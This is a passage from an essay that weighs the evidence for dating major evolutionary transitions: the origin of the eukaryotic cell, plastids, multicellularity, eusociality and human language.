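In the merger that produced the eukaryotic cell, the host belonged to a group called the Asgard archaea, and the bacterium that became the mitochondrion was related to the living alphaproteobacteria. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, dated three points in the process using a tree based on 62 genes, 18 fossil calibrations and cross-bracing:

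- **3.05 to 2.79 Ga:** the host's line separated from its closest known relatives among the archaea.
- **2.37 to 2.13 Ga:** the mitochondrial line separated from its closest known relatives among the bacteria.
- **1.80 to 1.67 Ga:** the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA), from which all living eukaryotes descend, began to diversify.

The merger joined two branches instead of splitting one, so it is not a branching point on such a tree. Kay and colleagues again used duplicated genes to date it and to see what happened along the branches. When a gene duplicated on the way to LECA and both copies survived, LECA's descendants inherited both, and the difference between the copies shows roughly when the duplication happened. Many of these copies now do jobs specific to eukaryotic cells. The duplication date gives a maximum age for a copy's present job, because the copy may have taken on that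 job long after it first appeared.

Kay and colleagues dated duplications in 135 gene families, 95 of archaeal origin and 40 of bacterial origin. The genes for actin, a protein that forms part of the cell's internal skeleton, began to duplicate around 2.8 Ga. They infer that the skeleton's network of fine tubes was probably in place by 2.7 Ga. Genes that control transport between the cell's internal membranes also duplicated early, starting with those for the compartments where the cell makes and packages its membranes and proteins. Those for the digestive compartments followed from about 2.4 Ga. Genes whose products now work in the nucleus duplicated between 2.86 and 2.08 Ga.

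Genes from the mitochondrial ancestor began to duplicate only around 2.2 Ga. Duplicated genes are much more common in eukaryotes than in prokaryotes, so Kay and colleagues take this as a sign that the bacterium was already living in its host. Some of the early duplicates belong to the machinery that brings proteins into the mitochondrion, which a free-living bacterium would not need. The merger would then have happened at about the time oxygen first built up in the air. By that point, 85% of the duplications in genes of archaeal origin had already happened.

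Kay and colleagues conclude that the host cell had a skeleton, internal membranes and at least the beginnings of a nucleus before it had mitochondria. They reject the view that mitochondria came first and supplied the energy that made a complex cell possible. They don't claim that the host was as large or as complex as a modern eukaryotic cell.

Their dates are less secure than the narrow ranges suggest. Earlier clocks put the start of the archaeal line between 2.90 and 2.09 Ga, the start of the mitochondrial line between 2.70 and 0.91 Ga, and LECA between 2.39 and 0.95 Ga. Kay and colleagues consider the cross-braced studies the most realistic, and theirs is among those with the most calibrations and genetic data. The spacing between the three points also stayed stable when they tested different trees and calibrations. But Javaux (2025), in *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem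 implies early eukaryogenesis*, reports another recent clock that puts the archaeal line at 2.67 to 2.19 Ga and the mitochondrial line at 2.58 to 2.12 Ga. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the host might have had hardly any time to become complex on its own. Everyone on Kay's team except Kay also worked on the LUCA study, which used the same kind of clock, so an error in the method could affect the preferred dates for both LUCA and eukaryotes.

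Fossils give some independent support for the date of LECA. Javaux describes cells from northern Australia, 1.78 to 1.73 billion years old, with shapes and openings that would have required an internal skeleton and internal membranes, and concludes that LECA is older than 1.75 billion years. Kay and colleagues are more cautious about fossils like these, because the case that they are eukaryotes depends largely on an actin skeleton, which the archaeal ancestors already had. The cells could belong to side branches that died out. A chain of cells from northern China, about 1.63 billion years old, is a better candidate for a descendant of LECA, since it may be an alga. Either way, complex cells existed by about 1.75 billion years ago, although they remained a minor part of life long afterwards.

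### An objection to the complex host

In *Eukaryogenesis*, the biochemist Dave Speijer (2026) argues that Kay and colleagues may have mistaken fast change for a long period of change. A bacterium that uses oxygen leaks reactive by-products that damage DNA. Even by the lowest estimate he cites, living mitochondria turn one in every 500 oxygen molecules into these by-products. The bacterium had evolved defences against oxygen, but the archaeal host had not. After the merger, the host's genes would have mutated rapidly, and selection would have strongly favoured new genes for repair and protection. If the genes changed five times as fast as usual for 100 million years, a molecular clock that did not account for the speed-up would give 500 million years. The order of the duplications could still be right even if their ages were badly inflated.

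Some circumstantial evidence supports Speijer. After the merger, cells added about 75 new parts to the mitochondrion's protein-making and energy-producing machinery, apparently at first only to stabilize components that mutations had weakened. Nothing similar happened when later cells took in plastids. Many of the duplicated genes in Kay and colleagues' own data help to repair DNA or remove damaged proteins, which fits a burst of oxidative damage.

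Speijer also argues that if complex hosts lived for hundreds of millions of years without mitochondria, some of their descendants might be expected to survive, yet every known eukaryote has mitochondria or had them in the past. The Asgard archaea that biologists have grown have long protrusions but no internal compartments. The older explanation for their absence was that cells with mitochondria outcompeted the rest. Speijer says this no longer fits if mitochondria contributed so little to making the cell complex. This is the weakest step in his argument, because mitochondria could give a complex cell a decisive advantage even if it had become complex without them.

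Speijer suggests how the dates could be wrong, but he has not reanalysed the genes or estimated the size of the error. He accepts that most researchers favour a complex host and that Kay and colleagues may well be right. They admit that the real pattern of rates was probably more complicated than any current method can capture. Finding an archaeon that has a nucleus and can engulf other cells would settle the matter in their favour. Until then, the date of the merger is more certain than the claim about what the host looked like beforehand, because the date comes mainly from the genes of the bacterium, which was used to oxygen. If Speijer is right, most of the changes that made the cell eukaryotic came soon after the merger, and the transition was much shorter.

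### Sex and plastids

Sex probably arose between the merger and LECA. According to Javaux, the consensus is that LECA already had meiosis and could reproduce with or without sex. Kay and colleagues think that bacterial genes, from the mitochondrial ancestor and other sources, contributed to meiosis. That would mean meiosis arose after about 2.2 Ga, and it must have arisen before LECA, which dates to about 1.75 Ga.

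Fossils provide only a much younger minimum age. Red algae descend from LECA, so a fossil red alga shows that LECA, and with it sex, already existed. The red alga *Bangiomorpha*, at a little over 1 billion years old, rules out the youngest published clock dates for LECA, at 0.95 Ga, but does not show whether sex is 1.1 or 2.1 billion years old. Szathmáry's decision to treat sex as part of the eukaryotic transition looks sensible, because nobody can measure an interval between the two.

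The first plastids came later. The molecular clock that Javaux reports dates the split between their lineage and free-living cyanobacteria to between 2.14 and 1.73 Ga. This is a maximum age for plastids, because the lineage may have lived freely for a long time before a host acquired it. The fossil red alga *Bangiomorpha* gives a minimum of just over 1 Ga, since red algae have plastids. If the Chinese fossils at 1.63 Ga are algae, the minimum is about 600 million years older. About 1.6 Ga is therefore a reasonable working date, but it depends on a disputed identification. Javaux also dates the second, independent origin of plastids, in the amoeba *Paulinella*, to between 90 and 140 Ma, earlier than the 60 Ma given above.

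### Three dates for one transition

On Kay and colleagues' timescale, the eukaryotic cell took more than a billion years to form. A list that gives it a single entry could date it to at least three events: the branching of the archaeal line, the merger, or LECA. The choice changes both the interval after LUCA, which the table below places at 4.2 Ga, and the interval before the first plastids, at 1.6 Ga.

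| Date chosen for the eukaryotic cell | Interval since LUCA | Interval until the first plastids |
|---|---|---|
| Archaeal line branches off, 2.9 Ga | 1,300 million years | 1,300 million years |
| Merger with the bacterium, 2.2 Ga | 2,000 million years | 600 million years |
| LECA, 1.75 Ga | 2,450 million years | 150 million years |

The two intervals add up to 2,600 million years whichever date is used, so a later date lengthens the first and shortens the second. With the first date, evolution keeps an even pace. With the merger, the second interval is less than a third as long as the first, and with LECA it is about a sixteenth. If LUCA lived at 3.5 Ga, the first date would give an interval of 600 million years followed by one of 1,300 million, which is a slowdown. Someone could therefore argue for or against acceleration by choosing a suitable date, without misstating any facts.

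Each of the three dates also has a weakness. The date of the archaeal branching depends on which relatives biologists have found so far, and finding a closer one would make it younger. Nothing distinctively eukaryotic need have happened then, either. The merger best fits the individuality criterion, but the bacterium may have taken a long time to lose its independence. LECA marks a finished cell, but its age depends on which lineages survived. If all the eukaryotes on one side of the deepest split in their family tree died out, LECA would be a more recent ancestor, although nothing about the origin of the cell would have changed.

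The fairest comparison uses the same stage for every event. LUCA is a last common ancestor, so it should be compared with LECA and, for plastids, with the last common ancestor of the organisms that inherited them. A list based on the first merger or the first cooperative group would need equivalent dates for every transition, and nobody has them for the transitions before LUCA.

The table below gives the range for each event. The preferred dates follow Moody and colleagues for LUCA and Kay and colleagues for the stages of the eukaryotic cell, with LECA rounded to 1.75 Ga. The red algal fossils set the latest possible date for LECA, sex and plastids.

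| Event | Earliest (Ga) | Latest (Ga) | Preferred (Ga) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocells, chromosomes and the genetic code | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 to 4.2, in unknown order |
| Switch from RNA to DNA genes | 4.4 | After LUCA, if Forterre is right | Before 4.2 |
| LUCA | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Archaeal line leading to eukaryotes branches off | 3.05 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Merger with the mitochondrial ancestor | 2.7 | Before LECA | 2.2 |
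| Sex | After the archaeal line branches off | 1.0 | 2.2 to 1.75 |
| LECA | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| First plastids | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

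## Multicellularity and eusociality: dating events that happened many times

Only one origin of the eukaryotic cell has living descendants, so dating that transition means choosing a stage of a single event. Multicellularity and eusociality each arose many times in separate lineages, hundreds of millions of years apart. Giving each a single date means choosing one of its many origins. The repeated origins are also evidence about whether these steps were easy.

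### Counting the origins of multicellularity

The number of times multicellularity evolved depends on how it is defined. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* gives an older figure of at least 25 origins. Lamża (2023), in *Diversity of ‘simple’ multicellular eukaryotes*, used stated criteria to list 45 independent lineages among the eukaryotes alone, which fall into six types. In the best-known, which includes animals, cells stay together after they divide. In some slime moulds, separate cells crawl together to form one body. In certain early-branching fungi, internal walls divide up a body that has many nuclei. Lamża expects the true total to be close to a hundred, because biologists know too little about many microbes to place them. *Ancient reproductive modes and criteria of multicellularity* puts the minimum at 50 for eukaryotes and several dozen more for prokaryotes.

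Most of these organisms are simple. Their cells stick together but exchange few signals and mostly do the same work. In a complex multicellular body, cells send each other directed signals and form distinct tissues. Complex multicellularity has evolved only six or seven times, according to *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China* (Miao, Yin and colleagues, 2024), while *Evolutionary Transitions to Multicellularity* (Ratcliff, 2026) counts five lineages. The five usually listed are animals, land plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae such as kelp.

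Even complex multicellularity has no fixed definition. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* counts two undisputed origins, animals and plants, and at most 11 in total. The longer list includes one group of slime moulds, three groups of fungi, and two lineages each from the red algae, the green algae and plants (taken together), and the wider group that contains kelp. Biologists can therefore defend almost any number from two to a hundred, depending on the definition they use.

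### The oldest multicellular fossils

*Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* dates the earliest known multicellular organisms, cyanobacteria that grew in filaments, to between 2.45 and 2.25 Ga. That is before LECA and possibly before the merger that produced the eukaryotic cell.

Among eukaryotes, the oldest convincing case of multicellularity is *Qingshania magnifica*, the fossil from northern China that also helps to date LECA. Miao and colleagues dissolved shale in acid and studied 278 specimens. An ash bed about 40 metres above the fossils dates to 1,635 Ma, so the fossils are slightly older. Each specimen is a single unbranched row of cells, the widest almost a fifth of a millimetre across. Four specimens contain a small round structure that was probably a spore.

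Some bacteria have large cells, some form filaments of varied shape, and some make spores inside their cells, but no known bacterium has all three features. The carbon in the fossils also differs in structure from that in fossil cyanobacteria from the same rock. Living green algae are the closest match, so Miao and colleagues think *Qingshania* probably photosynthesized. Javaux says closer study of the cell walls would strengthen the comparison with green algae.

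Large bodies followed quickly. *Decimetre-scale multicellular eukaryotes* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes flattened fossils from 1,560 Ma, up to 30 centimetres long. A body this large need not be complex, since a large sheet of similar cells can live without specialised tissues. Older candidates include structures in 2.1-billion-year-old rocks in Gabon, but Miao and colleagues regard their biological origin as uncertain.

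### Red algae, animals and land plants

The oldest widely accepted red alga is *Bangiomorpha*, at about 1,050 Ma. It may be less closely related to living red algae than its discoverers thought. *Proterozoic microfossils continue to provide new insights* points out that its pattern of wedge-shaped cells may occur in several groups of red algae, so the fossil could belong to an early side branch.

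A disputed Indian fossil, *Rafatazmia*, would make red algae about 1,600 million years old. Accepting it moves the date for LECA in *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* from about 1,775 to 2,054 Ma. *Cryogenian Origins of Multicellularity in Archaeplastida* uses a molecular clock to date the last common ancestor of living red algae to between 1,613 and 1,284 Ma. Complex red algal bodies appear much later. *Three-dimensional reconstruction of ediacaran ceramiales (Rhodophyta) from the phosphorite doushantuo formation* describes specimens more than 580 million years old with large central cells inside several outer layers.

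For animals, the three kinds of evidence give different dates. The oldest undisputed body fossils are from 574 Ma. Fatty molecules typical of sponges occur in rocks from about 650 Ma. Molecular clock estimates range from about 590 to more than 800 Ma, mostly because analysts allow different maximum ages.

Palaeontologists set this limit by looking for a deposit that should have preserved animals but contains none. In *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026) compared several such deposits. With the Weng'an deposit in China, from about 590 Ma, as the limit, they estimated that animals originated at 590 Ma. With an Australian deposit from about 830 Ma, the estimate was 791 ± 54 Ma.

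They then tested whether the Weng'an deposit can support the younger limit. A deposit at Kheseen in Mongolia has similar microfossils, preserved in the same mineral, and also lacks definite animals, but it formed between about 550 and 526 Ma, when animals certainly existed. The absence of animals at Weng'an is therefore poor evidence that there were none. Lole Durbin and colleagues prefer older deposits that preserve both soft bodies and fatty molecules, and conclude that animals arose between about 800 and 700 Ma.

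Other recent work supports a later origin. *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence* dates the last common ancestor of animals to 617 to 606 Ma, and *The evolution of reproduction in Ediacaran–Cambrian metazoans* reports another clock estimate of 613 to 593 Ma. Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, however, defend an earlier range of 834 to 650 Ma. When Budd and Mann imposed a limit of 580 Ma on the same data, the estimated dates clustered at that limit, which suggests that the genetic data conflict with the limit.

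The older range looks more likely, because the Kheseen deposit undermines a main reason for the young limits and the sponge molecules are hard to reconcile with the later dates. But the older range implies that animals existed for more than 100 million years without leaving undisputed body fossils. A working date of 750 Ma could easily be wrong by 100 million years.

Land plants are younger, and their date is also disputed. *Reconstructing spore evolution recalibrates the timescale of land plant diversification* puts the last common ancestor of living land plants between 457 and 450 Ma. Its mean estimate is 55 million years younger than the one an earlier study obtained from the same genetic data, because the fossil calibrations changed. *Comprehensive sampling of mitochondrial genomes substantiates the Neoproterozoic origin of land plants* argues for an origin before 539 Ma. Multicellularity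 on this branch is older than land plants themselves, which descend from algae that already had many cells.

### Eusociality in insects, shrimps and mole-rats

Social behaviour rarely leaves fossils, so most dates for eusociality are indirect. If every living member of a group is eusocial, biologists usually infer that the group's last common ancestor was too. Fossils of distinct worker and queen forms give a minimum age. The figures below are approximate, and biologists still debate how many times eusociality arose among bees and wasps.

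| Group | Independent origins | Approximate date of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | One | 150 Ma |
| Ants | One | Between 170 and 100 Ma |
| Bees | Several | 90 Ma for the group with honeybees and bumblebees; 20 Ma for sweat bees |
| Wasps | Probably two or more | Probably before 66 Ma for paper wasps and hornets |
| Snapping shrimps that live in sponges | At least three | Within the last 10 million years |
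| African mole-rats | Probably two | Within the last 30 million years |

Either termites or ants could be the oldest case of eusociality, because the uncertainty range for ants includes dates before and after 150 Ma. The mole-rat date is a maximum. The naked and Damaraland mole-rat lineages split roughly 30 million years ago, and if each became eusocial independently, both did so after the split.

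Fewer cases qualify if colonies must show the mutual dependence and negligible conflict that West and colleagues require. Their examples include honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and the "higher" termites, a large and relatively recent branch of termites. Social aphids do not qualify because a female can still breed without her helpers, nor do stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, whose colonies have too much conflict. Cooperative vertebrates meet neither requirement, which would presumably exclude mole-rats. Mills and colleagues, however, count eusociality in the naked mole-rat as a major transition.

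The stricter criterion could also change the dates. Higher termites appeared roughly 50 million years ago, about 100 million years after the first termites. If only the higher termites completed the transition, the later date applies.

West and colleagues also find that strict eusociality has arisen only where offspring stay to help their parents and the mother has one mate for life. With one father, a helper is on average as closely related to a sibling as to its own child, so selection favors helping if it produces more than one extra sibling for each child the helper gives up. If every sibling has a different father, helping must produce more than two. Similarly, obligate multicellularity has evolved only where cells stay together after dividing and are therefore clones, whereas cells that crawl together have produced only bodies that exist part of the time.

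### Multicellularity in the laboratory

The best-studied experiments use brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Each day the experimenters let a culture stand briefly, then move the fastest-sinking cells to fresh food. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so this procedure favours multicellularity.

*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that yeast can evolve multicellular clusters in as little as seven days. A single mutation that disables the gene *ACE2* keeps new cells attached to their mother cells, in a branching pattern like a snowflake. As a cluster grows, its cells press against one another until a branch snaps off and starts a new cluster. The cells in the new cluster all descend from a single cell, so they are nearly always clones. Clusters can therefore reproduce, and have some protection against internal conflict, without either trait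 having to evolve separately.

A second yeast species gave a similar result. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* used a dairy yeast that diverged from brewer's yeast about 100 million years ago. Each day, the experimenters let ten populations settle for seven minutes and kept only the bottom 6.7% of each culture. Clusters appeared in all ten within the first 70 or so of about 400 generations.

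A longer experiment, described in *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits*, began with five populations that had *ACE2* already deleted and defective mitochondria that left them unable to use oxygen. The experimenters selected for large clusters every day for 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that after 400 to 600 transfers, the clusters were 20,000 times larger than their ancestors and 10,000 times tougher. The cells were less crowded, the bonds between them were stronger, and branches had become entangled, so that a cluster no longer broke when one bond did.

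Large clusters should have trouble feeding the cells in the middle. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (2025) shows how snowflake yeast avoid this without first evolving genes for a circulatory system. Their metabolism changes the density of the surrounding liquid, which creates currents that bring in nutrients, so even clusters visible to the naked eye keep growing exponentially.

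Selection for size may not be necessary. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* (2026) compared snowflake and single-celled yeast in cultures that the experimenters only regrew and diluted. The snowflake form outcompeted the single-celled form in a strain with a defect in a separate gene, which helps control cell division. The snowflake form may therefore spread as a side effect of selection for something else. The Max Planck Society's *Multicellularity may have evolved without direct benefits* (2026) reports a compatible result from a mathematical model. In a patchy environment, groups can spread without any direct advantage over single cells, for example by escaping competition.

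Yeast may be an unusually favourable choice, because its ancestors were multicellular. *Genetic and environmental determinants of multicellular-like phenotypes in fission yeast* dates the last common ancestor of brewer's yeast and fission yeast to 420–330 Ma and describes it as a multicellular fungus. Yeasts later became mainly single-celled, but they can still form filaments and clumps, so the experiments might have reactivated an old ability.

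Results from other organisms partly answer this objection. According to Ratcliff, groups have evolved within 100 to 750 generations in experiments with yeast, algae, bacteria and single-celled relatives of animals. One such relative, the choanoflagellate *Choanoeca flexa*, forms colonies in the wild by a mixture of cell division and aggregation, which may be an adaptation to splash pools whose saltiness changes as they repeatedly dry out and refill (Nature Asia, 2026).

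The snowflake yeast experiments are strong evidence that clusters evolve easily, but weak evidence about how animals or trees evolved. Snowflake yeast do not have tissues, and *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that selection for fast settling does not imitate any particular pressure in nature.

### Do many origins mean an easy step?

The 45 surviving origins of multicellularity in eukaryotes average one every 39 million years over the 1,750 million years since LECA, and counting extinct cases would shorten that interval. Simple multicellularity in eukaryotes therefore can't be a hard step, meaning one whose expected waiting time is long compared with the time a planet stays habitable.

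This conclusion applies only once eukaryotes exist. All 45 lineages inherited the same kind of cell, with an internal skeleton, signalling systems and elaborate control of genes, so they are not 45 independent trials starting from bacteria. Niklas and Newman (2019), in *The many roads to and from multicellularity*, ask whether the lineages also inherited a predisposition to multicellularity from a common ancestor. Ratcliff gives an example of how inherited genes can help. The green alga *Volvox* has separate body and reproductive cells, and the gene that keeps its body cells from reproducing derives from one that its single-celled ancestors used to respond to stress.

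Bacteria evolved multicellular filaments more than 2 billion years ago and became multicellular many more times. Yet *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria* notes that bodies with more than three cell types are presumably missing among prokaryotes. The origin of the eukaryotic cell could have been extremely unlikely even if the transitions that eukaryotes later made repeatedly were all easy.

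Another problem is that simple and complex multicellularity may differ greatly in difficulty. Miao and colleagues note that complex organisms appeared about a billion years after *Qingshania*, and conclude that simple multicellularity may be necessary for complex bodies but is not sufficient. Five complex lineages since LECA would average one every 350 million years, but their origins were not evenly spread. No known lineage became complex in the first several hundred million years after LECA, and then red algae, animals and land plants did so within about 350 million years of one another.

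*Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity* addresses why, if multicellularity evolves so easily, the lineages that now dominate took so long to diversify. Ratcliff considers whether life cycles, genome structure and the environment at the time influenced which lineages became complex. If the environment held all of them back, the long delay is little evidence of how improbable complex bodies were.

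The same caution applies to eusociality. The ancestors of eusocial termites, ants, bees, wasps, shrimps and mole-rats were already complex animals with nervous systems and parental care or family groups. The repeated origins of eusociality show that such animals, particularly those that paired for life, could evolve it fairly easily, but not how long a planet would take to produce such animals in the first place.

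### One-off origins that may not be improbable

Conversely, a single known origin is also weaker evidence of an improbable step than it seems. Mills and colleagues discuss a 2006 argument by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij that extinction can make a repeated innovation look unique. Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations are significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from before 540 Ma, as expected if the other examples had been lost over time.

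Vermeij then looked at innovations known to have evolved many times fairly recently, such as a tooth on the shell that some marine snails use to attack prey. Of the groups with a fossil record that had independently acquired such an innovation, between half and three quarters had five species or fewer, and groups that small die out easily. He also noted that if two closely related lineages evolved the same innovation at about the same time, later mutations could overwrite the genetic differences between them, and biologists would then mistake them for one lineage.

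Extinction could make an innovation that arose many times look as if it arose only once. Suppose an innovation arose ten times, and each lineage had an independent one in ten chance of leaving descendants today. On average, one lineage would survive. If at least one survived, there would be about a 59% chance that exactly one did, and biologists would then see a single origin.

Vermeij's evidence does not show that this happened to any particular transition. Early innovations might look unique because they were improbable, or because later life depended on them and so descends from one successful case. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler argued in 1986 that a trait controlled by many genes is unlikely to disappear without leaving traces in a lineage's descendants. This objection does not apply to Vermeij's argument, which is about lineages that left no descendants.

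The best concrete case is the second origin of plastids, which occurred in the amoeba *Paulinella* more than 900 million years after red algae already had them. Biologists had long treated the first origin as a one-off event. The amoeba's nucleus now holds genes that came from its plastids, and the proteins they encode travel back into the plastids, which is a hallmark of a true organelle. West and colleagues accept this second origin as a completed transition in individuality.

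Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, while the lineage with the older plastids contains more than 500,000 species of land plants and more than 19,000 species of microbes. If *Paulinella* had died out more than 540 million years ago, fossils would be the only possible evidence of it. Mills and colleagues argue that palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised those fossils as evidence of a second origin of plastids.

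They suggest that something similar could be true of eukaryotes. Some early fossils that look eukaryotic but match no living group might come from other mergers between bacteria and archaea. This is possible but much more speculative than the case of *Paulinella*, because no such lineage survives and nobody can sequence its genes.

An innovation may also remain unique because the first organisms to acquire it prevent others from succeeding, which biologists call incumbency. A newcomer's first version usually works badly and has to compete with a version that has improved for millions of years. For example, the first cyanobacteria to produce oxygen may have outcompeted any other bacteria that were beginning to evolve the same chemistry.

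Mills and colleagues give the example of light capture in bacteria, which evolved at least twice, once with chlorophyll and once with retinal, a pigment related to vitamin A. One system gets more energy from a given amount of light, and the other gets more from a given amount of protein. Neither can replace the other, but together they leave little room for a third. On this account, no third system evolved because the first two filled the available roles, not because the step was difficult.

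Incumbents can also change the environment. Oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began, so life could not easily start again even if its first origin had been likely.

*Paulinella* is a problem for the strongest version of the incumbency argument, because its plastid originated after algae had filled the world's sunlit waters for hundreds of millions of years. Incumbency may still have kept the group small. The biologists Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle similarly doubt that the ancestors of living eukaryotes drove all their near relatives to extinction, and call the idea "ecologically naive".

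A single known origin could therefore mean that the step was improbable, that repeats occurred but were lost, or that incumbents blocked later origins. Other evidence is needed to tell these explanations apart. *Paulinella* shows that the origin of plastids could be repeated at least once, but no repeat is known for the eukaryotic cell, so improbability remains a possible explanation there.

### Which origin supplies the date?

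A list could date multicellularity by its first origin, by the origin with the largest consequences, or by the one in the human lineage. The table uses 1,750 Ma for LECA and 150 Ma for the first eusocial insects.

| Origin chosen | Date | Interval since LECA | Interval until first eusocial insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in any organism: cyanobacteria | About 2,350 Ma | None; 600 million years before LECA | 2,200 million years |
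| First known in eukaryotes: *Qingshania* | 1,635 Ma | 115 million years | 1,485 million years |
| First widely accepted red alga | 1,050 Ma | 700 million years | 900 million years |
| Animals, by molecular clock | About 750 Ma | 1,000 million years | 600 million years |
| Animals, by body fossils | 574 Ma | 1,176 million years | 424 million years |
| Land plants | About 455 Ma | 1,295 million years | 305 million years |

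Depending on which eukaryotic origin of multicellularity is used, the first interval varies by a factor of eleven and the second by almost five. Dating multicellularity from *Qingshania* gives a very short interval followed by a very long one, while dating it from animals makes the second interval shorter than the first. If bacteria are included, multicellularity comes before the complete eukaryotic cell, and the usual order of the transitions is wrong.

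If *Qingshania* was an alga, its fossils are the earliest evidence for both plastids and multicellular eukaryotes. Both transitions then have the same minimum age, so their order and the interval between them are unknown.

The first of many origins also tends to come early for a statistical reason. If a single lineage would take 4 billion years on average to become multicellular, the first of 40 independent lineages would do so after an average of only 100 million years. A short interval before a repeated transition may therefore reflect the number of lineages that could make it, rather than a faster pace of evolution in any of them.

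Choosing the most consequential origin relies on hindsight, which is also Herron's objection to the category of limited transitions. Szathmáry gives multicellular plants, animals and fungi a main entry and classes other multicellular lineages as limited transitions. But the three main groups arose at different times, and there is no agreed measure of importance for choosing among them. Animals have the most known species, for example, while land plants make up most of the mass of living things.

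Counting only transitions in the human lineage gives a clearer rule, but it removes eusociality, so language comes next after the origin of animals. It also selects animals because the people making the list descend from them. A list that dates multicellularity by animals and eusociality by termites switches rules, using the human lineage for the first and the earliest known origin for the second.

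The first-origin rule is the better choice for questions about life as a whole, provided that the analyst applies it to every entry and allows for missing fossils.

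## Dating human language and cumulative culture

Human language is the last entry on both the 1995 and the 2015 lists. Speech leaves no fossils, and writing is only about 5,000 years old, so researchers date language from the genes of living people, the anatomy of extinct relatives, and ancient tools and ornaments. Most proposed dates fall between about 100 ka and 2 Ma. Much of the disagreement arises because different kinds of evidence date different things.

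### Capacity, use and cumulative culture

This transition introduced a new way of passing on information, in which people combine symbols by rules. A symbol is a sign whose meaning depends on convention, such as the word "dog". Syntax makes "the dog bit the man" mean something different from "the man bit the dog", and it lets a speaker put one sentence inside another, so there is no longest sentence. People can tell each other things that nobody has said before, and their listeners can pass these on. Language therefore has the unlimited range that Szathmáry looks for in an inheritance system, although it does not create a new biological individual.

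The capacity for language is the biological ability to learn and use a language. A newborn has it long before saying a first word, and a whole population could have had it before anyone spoke. The linguist Riny Huybregts has argued that people at first used language only for thought and began to communicate with it later.

Cumulative culture is learned know-how that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent. It may be older than full language, because people can learn a good deal by watching and by having someone guide their hands. It could also have grown much faster once people could explain things in words.

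### A latest date from the genes of living people

The best-supported date is a minimum age for the capacity for language. In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) start from the deepest known split among living people, between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and those of everyone else. People on both sides have language, and the world's roughly 7,000 languages have strikingly similar structures. If the capacity had evolved on only one side after the split, some people today should lack it or communicate in a fundamentally different way. No such population exists, so the capacity must be at least as old as the split.

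To date the split, Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic studies published between 2007 and 2023. The nine that used whole genomes gave a median of 136 ka. Three studies of the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, gave 138 ka, and three of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mother, gave 110 ka. The team estimated the split at about 135 ka, give or take 20,000 years. The individual studies span a wider range, with lower estimates as recent as 53 ka and upper estimates as old as 210 ka.

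The argument also requires that the capacity did not spread after the split. If the separated populations sometimes interbred, a useful mutation could have arisen later in one of them and spread to others. The mutation would have had to reach every population, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

A bigger limitation is that the method gives only a minimum age for the capacity. *Homo sapiens* was anatomically distinct by about 230 ka, and the capacity could have evolved then or long before. The same reasoning gives the same minimum age for anything that all living people share. For example, *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago*, published in November 2026, applies it to music. The split therefore cannot show whether music or language came first.

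### Did Neanderthals have language?

The ancestors of Neanderthals separated from ours between about 800 and 500 ka. If both lineages had language, the simplest explanation is that they inherited it from their common ancestor, which would make language several times older than the genomic limit.

Most researchers think that Neanderthals had some form of language, according to *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*. They disagree about how Neanderthals sounded. Philip Lieberman and Edmund Crelin reconstructed the vocal tract of a Neanderthal from La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France and used a computer program to explore every shape it could take. Because Neanderthals had longer faces and shorter necks than modern humans, the model could not produce the full range of human vowels. Other researchers dispute the reconstruction. Even if it is right, it is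 only weak evidence that Neanderthals lacked language, since a language can work with very few vowels.

The genetic evidence is also indirect. People with a damaged copy of the gene *FOXP2* have severe difficulties with speech. Neanderthals had the same form of its protein as living people do, so a difference in this protein would not have prevented them from speaking. But *FOXP2* has many functions besides speech, other animals have versions of it, and no single gene produces syntax.

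Stone tools suggest that Neanderthals were good at learning from one another. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, a doctoral thesis (Paige 2022), reports 9 to 13 different steps in the toolmaking sequences of Neanderthals and their close relatives (median 10.5, 6 sequences), and 7 to 15 in those of modern humans before 12 ka (median 10, 11 sequences). Both samples are small, and people who make complicated tools don't necessarily speak in complicated sentences. But the similar counts make it hard to argue that Neanderthals lacked language because their technology was simple.

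Miyagawa and colleagues take the opposite view of Neanderthals. They accept that Neanderthals sometimes buried their dead and decorated their bodies, but see consistent symbolic behaviour only in *Homo sapiens*. Their date does not depend heavily on this assumption, because the capacity for language would still have existed by 135 ka even if Neanderthals spoke fluently.

### Proposals of a much older protolanguage

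Some researchers think that a protolanguage with words but little or no syntax came long before modern language. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, suggests that language of some kind may have been necessary for the Acheulean, a tradition of making large hand-axes and cleavers. The oldest known examples date to about 1.75 Ma, and statistical estimates put the tradition's start at 1.82 Ma.

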